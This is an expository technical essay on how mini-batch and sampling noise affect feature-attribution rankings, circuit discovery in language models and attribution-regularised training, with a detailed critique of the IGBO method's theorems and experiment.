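A threshold theorem follows. A normal variable with mean μ_u − μ_v and standard deviation σ_uv is positive with probability Φ((μ_u − μ_v)/σ_uv). This probability exceeds α exactly when

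μ_u − μ_v > z_α · σ_uv

where z_α is the point at which Φ reaches α. For α = 0.5, z_α is zero, and the condition becomes μ_u > μ_v. For α = 0.95 it is the batch-size formula from above, rearranged.

The theorem holds only where the normal approximation is accurate. Suppose that u scores 0.005 higher than v on 99 examples in a hundred and 1 lower on the remaining one. The mean difference is about −0.005, so v matters more on average. But, as in the pregnancy example, 72 per cent of batches of 32 don't include the rare case, and u scores higher in all of them. The probability that s_u exceeds s_v is therefore 0.72, while the normal formula, given the true mean and variance, gives a value below 0.5.

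Finally, a transitivity theorem covers chains of arrows: if the graph contains u → v and v → w, it should also contain u → w. Adding the two threshold inequalities gives

μ_u − μ_w > z_α · (σ_uv + σ_vw)

The difference between u and w equals the difference between u and v plus the difference between v and w. The standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations, so σ_uw is at most σ_uv + σ_vw. The gap between u and w therefore passes its own threshold.

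Any two arrows in a chain already satisfy the two threshold inequalities that Fouladi and Rahmani list as additional conditions of this theorem, because by their threshold theorem an arrow exists only where its inequality holds.

Fouladi and Rahmani rely on the same conditions to rule out cycles such as u → v → w → u when α is above 0.5. The conditions are again unnecessary, and so is the transitivity theorem. The estimated probability can exceed 0.5 only if u has a higher estimated mean than v. Every arrow therefore runs from a higher estimated mean to a lower one, so no path can return to its starting point. This argument works for every α of at least 0.5, every batch size and every distribution of scores, as long as all pairs use the same estimated means. They suggest lowering α for a problematic edge, or removing the edge, to restore acyclicity, but this is never necessary because their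 rule can't produce a cycle.

An analyst who estimates the probability by counting batches instead of using the formula loses the guarantee. Suppose four batches rank the features A, B, C and D in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A ranks above B in three of the four batches, B above C in three, C above D in three, and D above A in three. With α = 0.7, counting produces the cycle A → B → C → D → A.

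### An acyclic graph can be wrong

The absence of cycles is no evidence that the arrows point the right way. Assigning a random number to each feature and drawing arrows from higher numbers to lower ones always produces an acyclic graph. Reversing every arrow in an acyclic graph also leaves it acyclic.

This kind of reversal could easily happen with IGBO, because Fouladi and Rahmani use two conventions for the direction of an arrow. It points towards the more important feature when they define an expert's constraints, but away from it when they build the graph from data. A programmer who mixed the two could train a model towards the opposite of the intended order, and a check for cycles would not reveal the mistake.

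Whether the arrows are right depends on the data used to draw them. Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment had ten features, set α to 0.7, and used 50 batches of 32 from a validation set of 200 points. They do not report how large a gap an arrow requires, but it can be calculated from these settings. The value of z_α for α = 0.7 is 0.524, and the gap between two means in a batch of 32 has a standard deviation of s/√32, where s is the standard deviation of the gap for a single point. An arrow therefore requires an estimated gap of at least 0.524s/√32, or about 0.093s.

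Fifty independent batches would contain 1,600 examples. The average gap would have a standard error of s/40, which puts the threshold at 3.7 standard errors from zero. But 200 points can fill 50 batches only if each point appears about eight times. Reusing the points brings the average gap closer to its value on those 200 points, which itself has a standard error of s/√200, or 0.071 s, as an estimate for the population. The threshold is only 1.3 of these standard errors. In general, for n distinct examples and batches of size B, it is

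z_α · √(n/B)

Fouladi and Rahmani do not say how they drew the batches. If they drew each one without replacement, the batch means would vary about 8 per cent less, and the threshold would fall to about 1.2 standard errors.

False arrows are much more common at a threshold of 1.3 standard errors than at 3.7. If two features are equally important in the population, an arrow appears between them, in either direction, in about 19 per cent of datasets at 1.3 and about one in 5,000 at 3.7. If all ten features were equally important, the graph at 1.3 would contain eight or nine false arrows on average. The features in the experiment probably do differ in importance, which makes mistakes rarer. With 200 points, keeping the probability of any reversed arrow among the 45 pairs below 5 per cent requires a threshold of 3.06 standard errors, or an α of about 0.89.

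The graph also depends on the batch size, because α refers to the means of a single batch. If the estimated gap is 0.05 s, the estimated probability is 0.61 for batches of 32 and 0.71 for batches of 128. With α = 0.7, the graph has an arrow only for the larger batches, even though the network and the examples are the same.

### Bootstrapping a ranking

Fouladi and Rahmani recommend the bootstrap for small batches, where the normal approximation is doubtful. With 200 patients, one draws 200 times with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes every feature's mean and the ranking. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often each pair of features keeps its order. All features share the same resampled patients, so the method accounts for correlations between scores without a formula.

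For one pair of features, the share of bootstrap samples that keep the observed order is close to Φ(estimated gap / standard error), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the experiment, a pair exactly at IGBO's threshold would keep its order in about 90 per cent of bootstrap samples of 200 points. The corresponding α is lower, at 0.7, because it applies to smaller batches of 32 points.

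The bootstrap can also correct for multiple comparisons. Each repetition yields the largest deviation, in standard errors, of any pair's gap from its original estimate. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the cut-off for every pair. For ten independent features of equal variance, the cut-off is about 3.16 standard errors, slightly less strict than the two-sided Bonferroni cut-off of 3.26.

Neither the normal interval nor the bootstrap can make up for rare cases that are missing from the data. If none of the 200 patients is pregnant, the rank of pregnancy appears more certain than it is.

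### Circuits from edge attribution patching

Ranking is harder when there are thousands of candidates. To explain how a language model does a task, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 of these connections, called edges. A common test is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary".

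To measure an edge's effect exactly, researchers run the model on this clean prompt but replace the activation that the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, for instance one with different names. They then record the change in a metric m, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Doing this for every edge takes a great many runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. If a is the activation that an edge carries, its score is

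(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. The score is exact if m is linear in a. If m = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but the derivative at 1 is 2 and the estimate is only 4. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input, as integrated gradients does. In this example the average derivative between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct answer, 8.

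The scores of many prompts are then averaged, and a selection rule keeps the edges that matter most.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much such circuits vary. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they used edge attribution patching, so the approximation adds variation of its own.

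Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio of an edge is low. This is correct for a single prompt, but averaging over prompts raises the ratio. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, which is accurate enough to separate an important edge from a negligible one. Edges close to the selection cut-off are harder to rank. Suppose two edges have mean scores of 1.00 and 0.95, standard deviations equal to their means, and independent scores. By the formula above, ordering them correctly with 95 per cent probability takes about 2,060 prompts.

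Méloux and colleagues compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten edges each, with eight in common, have an index of 8/12, or about 0.67. The team ran EAP-IG on three tasks, changing the data in different ways, with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters.

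In the bootstrap design, 100 datasets were drawn with replacement from the original, and the whole procedure was repeated on each. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when new datasets were generated for the same task and 0.799 when the prompts were paraphrased.

The last average excludes the subject-verb agreement task because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase its simple prompts. For the five model-task combinations that all three designs cover, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small was the most stable in the study, with an index of exactly 1 under the bootstrap, but it was also the least informative because it consisted of a single edge.

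Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap exceeds 0.8. Only one of their eight circuits, the one with a single edge, meets this threshold.

Their figures of 0.071 and 0.086 come from changing the method while keeping the data fixed. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven versions of edge attribution patching, each against the median circuit of the seven. For indirect object identification, one version found nine edges and the median circuit had six, with one edge in common, so the index was 1/14, or 0.071. But most of these circuits disagreed with the full model on about 69 per cent of prompts. The low overlap therefore shows that the choice of method strongly affects which circuit is found, but not that several different circuits each explain the behaviour well.

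### Why another study found stable circuits

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They present CircuitKIT, a software library from Lexsi Labs, and describe circuits from edge attribution patching and its variants as "highly stable" across data resamples. With EAP-IG, they obtained average Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92 for six models on two tasks. Three of these combinations of model and task also appear in the study by Méloux and colleagues. One of them uses a task in which the model must complete a date range with a later year.

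| Model and task | Méloux and colleagues, bootstrap | Méloux and colleagues, new datasets | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Seth and colleagues repeated the discovery on independent samples of the task's data, which is closer to the new-dataset design than to the bootstrap. Their results are also close to those in the new-dataset column, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

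Part of the agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies compared circuits made of different components. Méloux and colleagues compared small sets of edges, about 20 in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Two random sets of 20 out of 32,491 edges would almost never share an edge. Seth and colleagues compared sets of nodes, meaning whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and kept 70 per cent of them. Two random selections of that size have an expected index of about 0.54.

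The index is also different for the nodes that a circuit leaves out. If two circuits each keep 70 per cent of the nodes and have an index of 0.80, the sets of excluded nodes have an index of only 0.59. The second figure is the relevant one for pruning, which removes the excluded nodes. Each of the study's averages also comes from three samples and thus three pairs of circuits, whereas 100 bootstrap datasets provide 4,950 pairs. Seth and colleagues acknowledge the small number of samples as a limitation.

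Méloux and colleagues found lower overlaps in their bootstrap design than with new datasets, and they attribute the low figures to sampling noise. But the mean of a bootstrap sample of n prompts varies almost as much as the mean of n new prompts, so sampling noise alone should produce similar overlaps in both designs. The quality of the circuits also differed. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap design and on 15 per cent with new datasets. Something besides resampling probably changed, such as the number or type of prompts. Until somebody runs both designs on matched data, 0.561 is not a reliable estimate of sampling noise alone.

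### Significance tests for important units

Even if a ranking is stable, its top-ranked units could matter no more than others. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing the units it selects with random sets of the same size. Its method ranks attention heads and feed-forward weight matrices without using corrupted prompts. For each of 100 prompts, it averages the parameter gradient over five paraphrases to suppress the effect of wording. It then looks for directions that the 100 averages share and ranks units by how much they contribute to those directions.

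For each selected set, Zhang and colleagues restricted the model's internal activations to directions associated with that set and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer rose. They expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean result for random sets. A group of nine units that they call universal improved the answers on all twelve tasks, with a z-score of at least 5 on nine of the tasks.

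The main results table covers twelve sets on twelve tasks and marks every z-score of at least 2 in either direction. If the z-scores of irrelevant sets are approximately normal, six or seven of the 144 entries would be marked by chance. One of the twelve sets is a random control of 22 units, which is marked on one task. A Bonferroni correction for 144 tests would raise the cut-off to about 3.6, and the universal group still passes it on at least nine tasks.

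Some of the more specific findings are less clear. According to the text, two heads for comparing numbers have z-scores below 1 on all ten unrelated tasks, but the table marks four of those ten as significant.

These tests evaluate whole sets of units and don't check the order within a set. Nine units can outperform every random group of nine even if the first and ninth swap ranks whenever the prompts change. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as stable across different wordings of a task. A direct test of that claim would draw new paraphrases, repeat the ranking and count how often each pair of units keeps its order.

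## Training a model on its own attribution scores

A ranking of features can reveal that a hospital's network relies on the wrong ones. To change the network, one can train it on the ordinary task loss plus an attribution loss, which penalizes attribution scores that an expert considers wrong. Each weight update then depends on attribution scores from one small batch, so mini-batch noise affects what the network learns as well as how it is explained.

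### Right for the Right Reasons and attribution priors

An early method of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. An expert supplies a mask for each training example, with a 1 for every feature that should not matter and a 0 for the rest. On a scan, the mask might cover the corner where the hospital prints its name. The attribution loss, as *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) writes it, is

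Σₙ Σ_d ( M_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

where M_nd is the mask for feature d of example n and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Large derivatives in the masked area raise the loss, so training shrinks them. Ross and colleagues found that networks trained this way could learn rules that generalise even when several rules fit the training data. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) states the premise: if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then making them match domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too.

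Gradient descent on such a loss requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the parameters. For example, the earlier function with a learned weight w is f = x₁²x₂ + w·x₂. Its input gradient for feature 2 is x₁² + w, which equals 6 at the input (2, 3) when w = 2. Squaring this gives a penalty of 36, whose derivative with respect to w is 2 · 6 = 12. A step of size 0.1 lowers w to 0.8 and the input gradient to 4.8. In a deep network, software computes such derivatives by backpropagating twice, first to the input and then through that whole computation to the weights.

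This second pass can give the wrong derivative in networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if f is max(x − b, 0) and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the input gradient is 1 for patients with x above b and 0 for the others. The average squared gradient is therefore 1 − b, and its derivative with respect to b is −1. But for almost every patient, a tiny change in b does not change the input gradient, so software computes a derivative of 0 whatever the batch size. Smooth units such as softplus avoid this error.

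In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) let the penalty be any differentiable function of the attributions and called it an attribution prior. Better attributions take more computation, however. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for one set of scores, so penalising those scores would add hundreds of evaluations to every training step. They instead proposed expected gradients, which randomly samples baselines from the training data and positions along the path, with k draws for each mini-batch.

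Averaging a small number of draws, k, for each attribution makes training faster but the attributions noisier. If the penalty squares an attribution and a single draw has variance v, the expected penalty is too high by v/k. A larger batch does not remove this excess, because the penalty for every example in it is biased upward.

Training with even a moderate k takes a lot of time and memory. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using expected gradients with 32 baselines took 1.12 seconds and 14.57 GB of memory per iteration. The paper's own method took 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB. It removes the bias terms from the network so that one gradient gives the same scores as integrating gradients along the path from a zero baseline.

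### The score and the penalty in IGBO

The loss in *Right for the Right Reasons* sums one term per example, so its average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the full-data average. IGBO instead penalises a function of the batch average, because Fouladi and Rahmani want to constrain how a network treats patients in general, without a mask for each patient.

IGBO starts from integrated gradients for each feature k at each time step t of a record. Fouladi and Rahmani turn them into a score Hₖ between 0 and 1, which they call "argument satisfaction":

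Hₖ(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ 1/(1 + β·hₜₖ)

Here T is the number of time steps, β is a positive constant and hₜₖ is the absolute difference between the total change in the output at step t and the part attributed to feature k up to that step. With β = 1, a single time step and a total change of 18, attributions of 8 and 10 give scores of 1/11 and 1/9. An attribution of 30 would score only 1/13, so the score does not measure importance in the usual sense.

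Elsewhere, Fouladi and Rahmani call Hₖ a relative importance score and assume in their proofs that it lies between −1 and 1. That name and range fit the signed shares of attribution described earlier better than they fit this formula. The choice between the two does not affect the noise theorem, which concerns only the gradients of the two losses.

The penalty is the one described earlier. If d is the batch's mean difference between two features' scores and the user's interval runs from a to b, it is

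max(a − d, 0) + max(d − b, 0)

and IGBO averages it over all pairs in its importance graph. With limits of 0.1 and 0.3, a difference of 0.04 costs 0.06, a difference of 0.2 costs nothing and a difference of 0.35 costs 0.05.

### How IGBO combines the two gradients

Let g₁ be the parameter gradient of the task loss and g₂ that of the attribution loss. When the two gradients conflict, a small step against their weighted average can raise one of the losses. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the average with weights 0.4 and 0.6 is (−0.2, 0.6). Its dot product with g₁ is −0.2, so a small step against it raises the task loss.

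Fouladi and Rahmani therefore use a rule P with two branches and a trade-off weight λ between 0 and 1:

P = λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ if g₁·g₂ ≥ 0

P = λg₂⊥ + (1 − λ)g₁⊥ if g₁·g₂ < 0

Here g₂⊥ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²)g₁ is the part of g₂ perpendicular to g₁, and g₁⊥ is the part of g₁ perpendicular to g₂. The weights move by −ηP, where η is the step size. In the example, g₂⊥ is (0, 1) and g₁⊥ is (0.5, 0.5), so λ = 0.4 gives P = (0.3, 0.7). The dot products of P with g₁ and g₂ are 0.3 and 0.4, both positive, so a small step lowers both losses.

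The proof that this always works is correct. In the second branch, the dot product of P with g₁ is (1 − λ)‖g₁⊥‖², because g₂⊥ is orthogonal to g₁. Similarly, the dot product of P with g₂ is λ‖g₂⊥‖². Both are positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. However, the proof assumes that g₁ and g₂ are exact.

### The noise theorem

IGBO computes both gradients on a mini-batch, so it applies P to g₁ + e₁ and g₂ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors. Fouladi and Rahmani assume that each error has mean zero and covariance σᵢ²·I, meaning the same variance σᵢ² in every direction. Their theorem states that

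E[P(g₁ + e₁, g₂ + e₂, λ)] = P(g₁, g₂, λ) + O(σ²)

and that the variance of the update is also O(σ²), which means at most a constant times σ² when σ² is small. A corollary sets σ² = σ₀²/B, by the 1/B law, and concludes that the bias and the variance of the update both scale as 1/B.

Fouladi and Rahmani submitted the paper on 2 January 2026 and revised it four days later. In the abstract of that revision, they already claimed that their analysis "proves robustness to mini-batch noise", and they keep the claim in the current version. The theorem in the current version is about noisy gradients in general, and only the corollary is about mini-batches.

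Both results compare a single weight update with the update that exact gradients would have produced at the same weights, and neither is about attribution scores. Suppose a model computes w·x with loss (w² − 1)², and training starts at w = 0, where the exact gradient is zero. Any small error pushes w to one side, and training then carries it to 1 or −1. The attribution of x is therefore positive in some runs and negative in others, even if the errors have mean zero and arbitrarily small variance.

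### The proof line by line

The proof begins with the claim that P is "smooth (piecewise linear)". A piecewise linear function need not be smooth; the absolute value, for example, has a corner at zero. P has neither property everywhere. Its first branch is linear in the gradients, but its second contains quotients, so it is curved. Each branch is smooth by itself as long as neither gradient is zero.

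Next, the proof expands P in a Taylor series around the exact gradients, which gives P(g₁, g₂, λ) plus terms linear in the errors and a remainder of order ‖e‖². The expansion is valid only if the noisy gradients are in the same branch as the exact ones.

In the third line, taking the expectation removes the linear terms because the errors have mean zero, which leaves a bias of order σ² from the remainder. For a network with p weights, however, the expected value of ‖e‖² is pσ², and O(σ²) omits the factor p. This factor matters in the second branch, which divides by the squared length of the noisy task gradient, whose average is ‖g₁‖² + pσ₁². If p is large and these two terms are equal, the denominator is about twice its correct value and, for independent errors, the projection removes only about half of the conflict on average. The bias falls as 1/B only once the batch is large enough that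 pσ₁² is small compared with ‖g₁‖².

Finally, the proof takes the variance of the linear terms, which is proportional to σ². This step is correct within one branch. It does not require equal variance in all directions, so unequal noise would change the constants in the theorem but not the rate.

The formula is linear in the first branch, so the Taylor expansion has no remainder there. All of the bias in that branch comes from batches that cross into the other branch, and the expansion doesn't account for those batches.

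### A jump between the branches

Fouladi and Rahmani do not examine what happens at the border, but it follows from their definition of P. As g₁·g₂ rises to zero from below, g₁⊥ approaches g₁ and g₂⊥ approaches g₂. The second branch therefore approaches λg₂ + (1 − λ)g₁. At zero, the first branch gives λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂. The difference between them is

(2λ − 1)(g₁ − g₂)

The two gradients swap weights when they go from agreeing to conflicting. If a user sets λ = 0.8 to favour the task, the task gradient gets a weight of 0.8 when the gradients barely agree, but 0.2 when they barely conflict.

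When g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0, 1) and λ = 0.8, the dot product of g₁ and g₂ is zero, so exact gradients give the update (0.8, 0.2). If the gradients have small errors that are independent and symmetric around zero, the dot product is positive in half of all batches and negative in the other half. The update is close to (0.8, 0.2) when the dot product is positive and close to (0.2, 0.8) when it is negative, so the average update is about (0.5, 0.5).

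A larger batch makes the errors smaller, but they still change the sign of the product half the time, so a bias of about (−0.3, 0.3) and a variance of about 0.09 in each coordinate remain at every batch size. The theorem is false at this point. The average is (0.5, 0.5) for every value of λ.

Gradients are rarely exactly orthogonal, but a noisy product can have the wrong sign whenever the true product is small compared with the noise. Suppose instead that g₂ is (0.1, 1), so the product is 0.1, and that the errors are independent and normal with σ₀ = 1.

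| Batch size | Batches in the wrong branch |
|---|---|
| 32 | 35% |
| 128 | 21% |
| 512 | 6% |
| 2,048 | 0.07% |

This problem also affects large networks. Two unrelated directions in a space of p dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√p, or 0.001 for a million weights. If the error in each gradient is independent and has the same norm as the gradient, the two errors together shift the cosine by about √3/√p. Noise then puts a third of all batches in the wrong branch, regardless of the network's size. In a real network, the task and attribution gradients are related, so the true share may be higher or lower.

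### What survives of the 1/B rate

If the exact gradients are fixed, nonzero and not orthogonal, the 1/B rate holds. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of batches in the wrong branch is at most τ²/(g₁·g₂)², where τ² is the variance of the noisy product. Since τ² falls as 1/B, so does the bound, and the bias is of the same order. But the bound's constant scales as 1/(g₁·g₂)². For the gradients in the table, the bound is about 201/B, which is above 1 and therefore uninformative for batches of 32 or 128. With normal noise, the true share falls much faster than the bound once B is large enough.

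At λ = 0.5, P is continuous because swapping equal weights changes nothing, but its slope changes abruptly at the border. Each batch with a negative product adds a correction proportional to the size of that product, and batches with a positive product do not offset it. With g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0, 1) and σ₀ = 1, the resulting bias is about 0.28/√B in each coordinate. The average update is (0.55, 0.55) for batches of 32 and (0.525, 0.525) for batches of 128, compared with the exact (0.5, 0.5). Quadrupling the batch size halves the bias, whereas under the corollary it would fall to a quarter. The error is fairly harmless here because it lengthens the step without changing its direction.

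Swapping λ and 1 − λ in the second branch would remove the jump for every λ. The resulting update, λg₁⊥ + (1 − λ)g₂⊥, still lowers both losses, by the same argument as before, and it approaches the first branch at the border. The kink would remain, so the bias at orthogonality would still fall only as 1/√B.

### Two gradients from one batch

IGBO computes both gradients on the same examples, so their errors are usually correlated. For example, a patient with extreme values can have an unusual effect on both the task loss and the attribution loss. The expected product of the noisy gradients is then g₁·g₂ + c/B, where B is the batch size and c is the average product of one patient's two deviations. If g₁·g₂ is −0.1 and c is 10, the expected product for batches of 32 is 0.21, which is positive even though the gradients conflict on the full data. For batches of 1,000, it is −0.09, close to the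 true value.

The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, and their correlation does not change its rate away from the border. Computing the two gradients on separate batches would remove the shift in the product but would require processing more examples.

The penalty is more of a problem because Fouladi and Rahmani define the full attribution loss as the expected penalty over random batches. The batch penalty is then unbiased by definition, but the quantity it estimates depends on B. When the true mean difference is at the edge of the interval, the expected penalty is positive even though the penalty on the full data is zero. With limits of 0.1 and 0.3, a true mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of s = 0.3 across patients, the expected penalty is about 0.4 · s/√B, or 0.021 for batches of 32 and 0.011 for batches of 128.

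The two losses also have different minima. On the full data, every mean difference between 0.1 and 0.3 is equally good. The expected batch penalty is smallest at 0.2 if the noise is symmetric. It also falls when s falls, so training with small batches pushes the network to treat patients more alike. Some users may want this, but they did not ask for it when they set the limits, and the effect weakens as the batch grows.

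The corollary's premise that σ² falls as 1/B can also fail. When the true mean difference lies on a limit, about half of all batches incur a penalty, and its gradient is roughly as long as ∇d, the gradient of the mean difference. The penalty and its gradient are zero for the remaining batches, so the variance of the penalty gradient is about ‖∇d‖²/4 whatever the batch size.

Training can easily end up in this situation. If the task loss pulls a difference out of its interval, the penalty pulls it back only as far as the limit, where the two may balance. The network then settles where the noise in the attribution gradient is most persistent.

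ReLU networks also have the error described earlier. Backpropagation omits the effect of units switching on or off, and summing over points along the integration path does not recover it. The error in the attribution gradient therefore has a nonzero mean, which violates the theorem's first premise.

### Convergence with exact gradients

Fouladi and Rahmani also prove that IGBO converges over a whole run of updates. They assume that both losses are bounded below and smooth, with gradients that change at a bounded rate. The step sizes must either produce a sufficient decrease each time or shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. Under these conditions, every point that the weights keep returning to is Pareto stationary, meaning that, to first order, no direction lowers both losses at once.

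This theorem applies P to exact gradients, so it does not describe training on mini-batches. Adding the noise theorem does not fill this gap, because convergence proofs for noisy gradients usually require a bias that vanishes or averages out over the steps, and step sizes that shrink fast enough to suppress the variance. The bias at P's jump neither vanishes nor averages out. The smoothness assumption also excludes the penalty on the full data, because the penalty has kinks at the limits.

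One step of the proof is wrong even for exact gradients. It treats P as the steepest direction that lowers both losses, so that known results about that direction can be used. There is only one such direction at any point, but P gives a different direction for each λ.

Pareto stationarity is a weak property. Suppose an untrained network satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The penalty is zero for all nearby weights, so no direction lowers it, and the network is Pareto stationary even if it predicts badly. Fouladi and Rahmani also list a negligible attribution gradient as a reason to stop the algorithm early. Taken literally, this rule would end training at the first batch that violates no constraint.

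### The experiment

Fouladi and Rahmani tested IGBO by transferring an importance graph from a teacher network to a simpler student. They drew ten-feature inputs from a normal distribution and computed the target with a random network of 16 ReLU units, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. They gave the teacher the same structure as the random network and trained it for 120 epochs on 1,000 points in batches of 32. The student was a linear model, which they trained once with the task loss alone and once with both losses through P with λ = 0.5.

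For each pair of features in the graph, the permitted interval was the teacher's mean difference plus or minus one standard deviation, with a lower limit of at least 0.005. The results are averages over five runs, reported without a measure of spread.

| Model | Validation error (mean squared) | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.85 | not given |
| Student, task loss only | 1,004 | 0.0004 |
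| Student, IGBO | 292 | 0.0005 |

The teacher's error in the table is more than 180 times higher than in the text, which puts it "well below 0.01". According to the discussion, the student without constraints also violated the importance ranking more, but its attribution loss in the table is slightly lower.

IGBO reduced the student's error by 71 per cent, and Fouladi and Rahmani conclude that the constraints guide training towards better solutions. They suggest that the student trained without IGBO converged to "a sub-optimal minimum". But a linear model's squared error is a convex function of its weights, so every minimum is the best possible fit to the training data. With 11 parameters and 1,000 training points, overfitting should raise the validation error by only about one per cent. The student trained without IGBO had more than three times the error of the other, which is also a linear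 model, so it almost certainly had not finished training. Ordinary least squares would find the best linear fit directly and provide a fair comparison.

If the experiment scored features by their signed shares, the students may not have learned anything about importance from the attribution loss either. With a baseline of zero, feature k's share of a linear model's output is wₖxₖ. If the inputs are centred on zero, this share averages to zero over the population, whatever the weights are. No linear student could then satisfy a constraint that one feature's average score be at least 0.005 higher than another's, and any effect of the attribution loss on training would come from sampling noise.

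This would also explain why the student that never saw the constraints satisfied them as well as the other student did. The intervals came from the teacher's scores on the 200 validation points, and chance imbalances among those points could shift the teacher's and students' scores in similar ways. Whether this happened depends on the score, the mean of the inputs and the baseline in the published code. Absolute shares and argument-satisfaction scores would not cancel, because both stay the same when every input changes sign.

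According to the abstract, the paper includes results on time-series data and a comparison with standard regularisation methods. In this experiment, however, each record has a single time step, and the only comparison is with a student trained without an attribution loss.

None of the results test the noise theorem. Fouladi and Rahmani report that IGBO's advantage held for several values of λ, but the table covers only λ = 0.5, the one value at which P has no jump. They do not vary the batch size or measure the bias or variance of an update. The theorem could be tested directly, without further training, by fixing the weights at several stages of a run, computing P on a few thousand batches at each of three sizes (32, 128 and 512 examples), and comparing the average update at each size with the update from the full data. Repeating this with λ = 0.8 at weights where the two gradients are almost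 at right angles would show how much the jump matters in practice.

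## Attributions of a network trained with mini-batches

Mini-batch noise also affects the attributions of a network trained on the task loss alone, because the order of the batches changes the final weights. A hospital that trains the same network twice on the same records can therefore get two different explanations for one patient.

### One weight and a constant step size

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model with a single weight. Let the output be w·x and the loss on example i be (h/2)(w − zᵢ)², where zᵢ is the weight that best fits that example. The curvature h is the rate at which the gradient changes with w. The full loss is lowest at w*, the mean of the zᵢ.

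Write d for the distance w − w*. A step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies d by 1 − ηh and adds an error of −η·e, where e is the error of the mini-batch gradient. If σ is the standard deviation of the gradient between examples, e has variance σ²/B. Each batch is independent of the ones before it, so the variance v of the distance changes from one step to the next according to

v_new = (1 − ηh)² · v + η²σ²/B

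In the long run v settles where v_new = v. Solving for v gives

v = ησ² / (B · h · (2 − ηh))

provided that ηh lies between 0 and 2. With η = 0.1, h = σ = 1 and B = 32, the variance is 0.0016 and the standard deviation of the weight is about 0.041. Gradient times input for an input of x = 3 is 3w, so this score has a standard deviation of 0.12 between training runs.

Whether a standard deviation of 0.12 matters depends on the margin between the two features' attributions. In the earlier function x₁²x₂ + w·x₂, integrated gradients gives 8 for feature 1 and 4 + 3w for feature 2. Suppose w varies between runs as calculated here. If w* is 2, feature 2 leads by 2 on average, or 16 standard deviations, and ranks first in practically every run. If w* is 1.4, it leads by only 0.2 on average, and with normal noise the order reverses in about 5 per cent of runs.

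When the steps are small, v is close to ησ²/(2Bh). Doubling the batch size at a fixed step size therefore halves the variance. People who train with larger batches often raise the step size in proportion, which cancels this reduction. With η = 0.2 and B = 64, the standard deviation is 0.042 instead of 0.041.

The initial weight hardly matters in this example. Each step multiplies its effect by 0.9, so less than 0.01 per cent remains after 100 steps. The variation between runs then comes from the most recent batches. If the step size shrinks to zero slowly enough, this variation disappears too, and every run ends at w*.

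Initial weights affect attributions more where the loss is flat. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two features are equal in every training example. Every batch then changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value regardless of which batches are drawn. If w₁ + w₂ must equal 2 to fit the data, a run that starts with a difference of 1 ends near (1.5, 0.5), and a run that starts with −1 ends near (0.5, 1.5). Both runs give the same predictions whenever the features are equal, but their attributions rank the features in opposite orders. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would remove the difference between the weights.

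The loss (w² − 1)² from the previous section is the opposite case, because only the batches determine the sign of the final weight. In a deep network, the initial weights and the batches can both matter, and their effects can interact.

### Replacing one training example

The formula for v assumes a quadratic loss, which deep networks do not have. A more general approach uses algorithmic stability. In 2016, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded how much replacing one training example changes the result of stochastic gradient descent. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) extends this argument to attribution maps.

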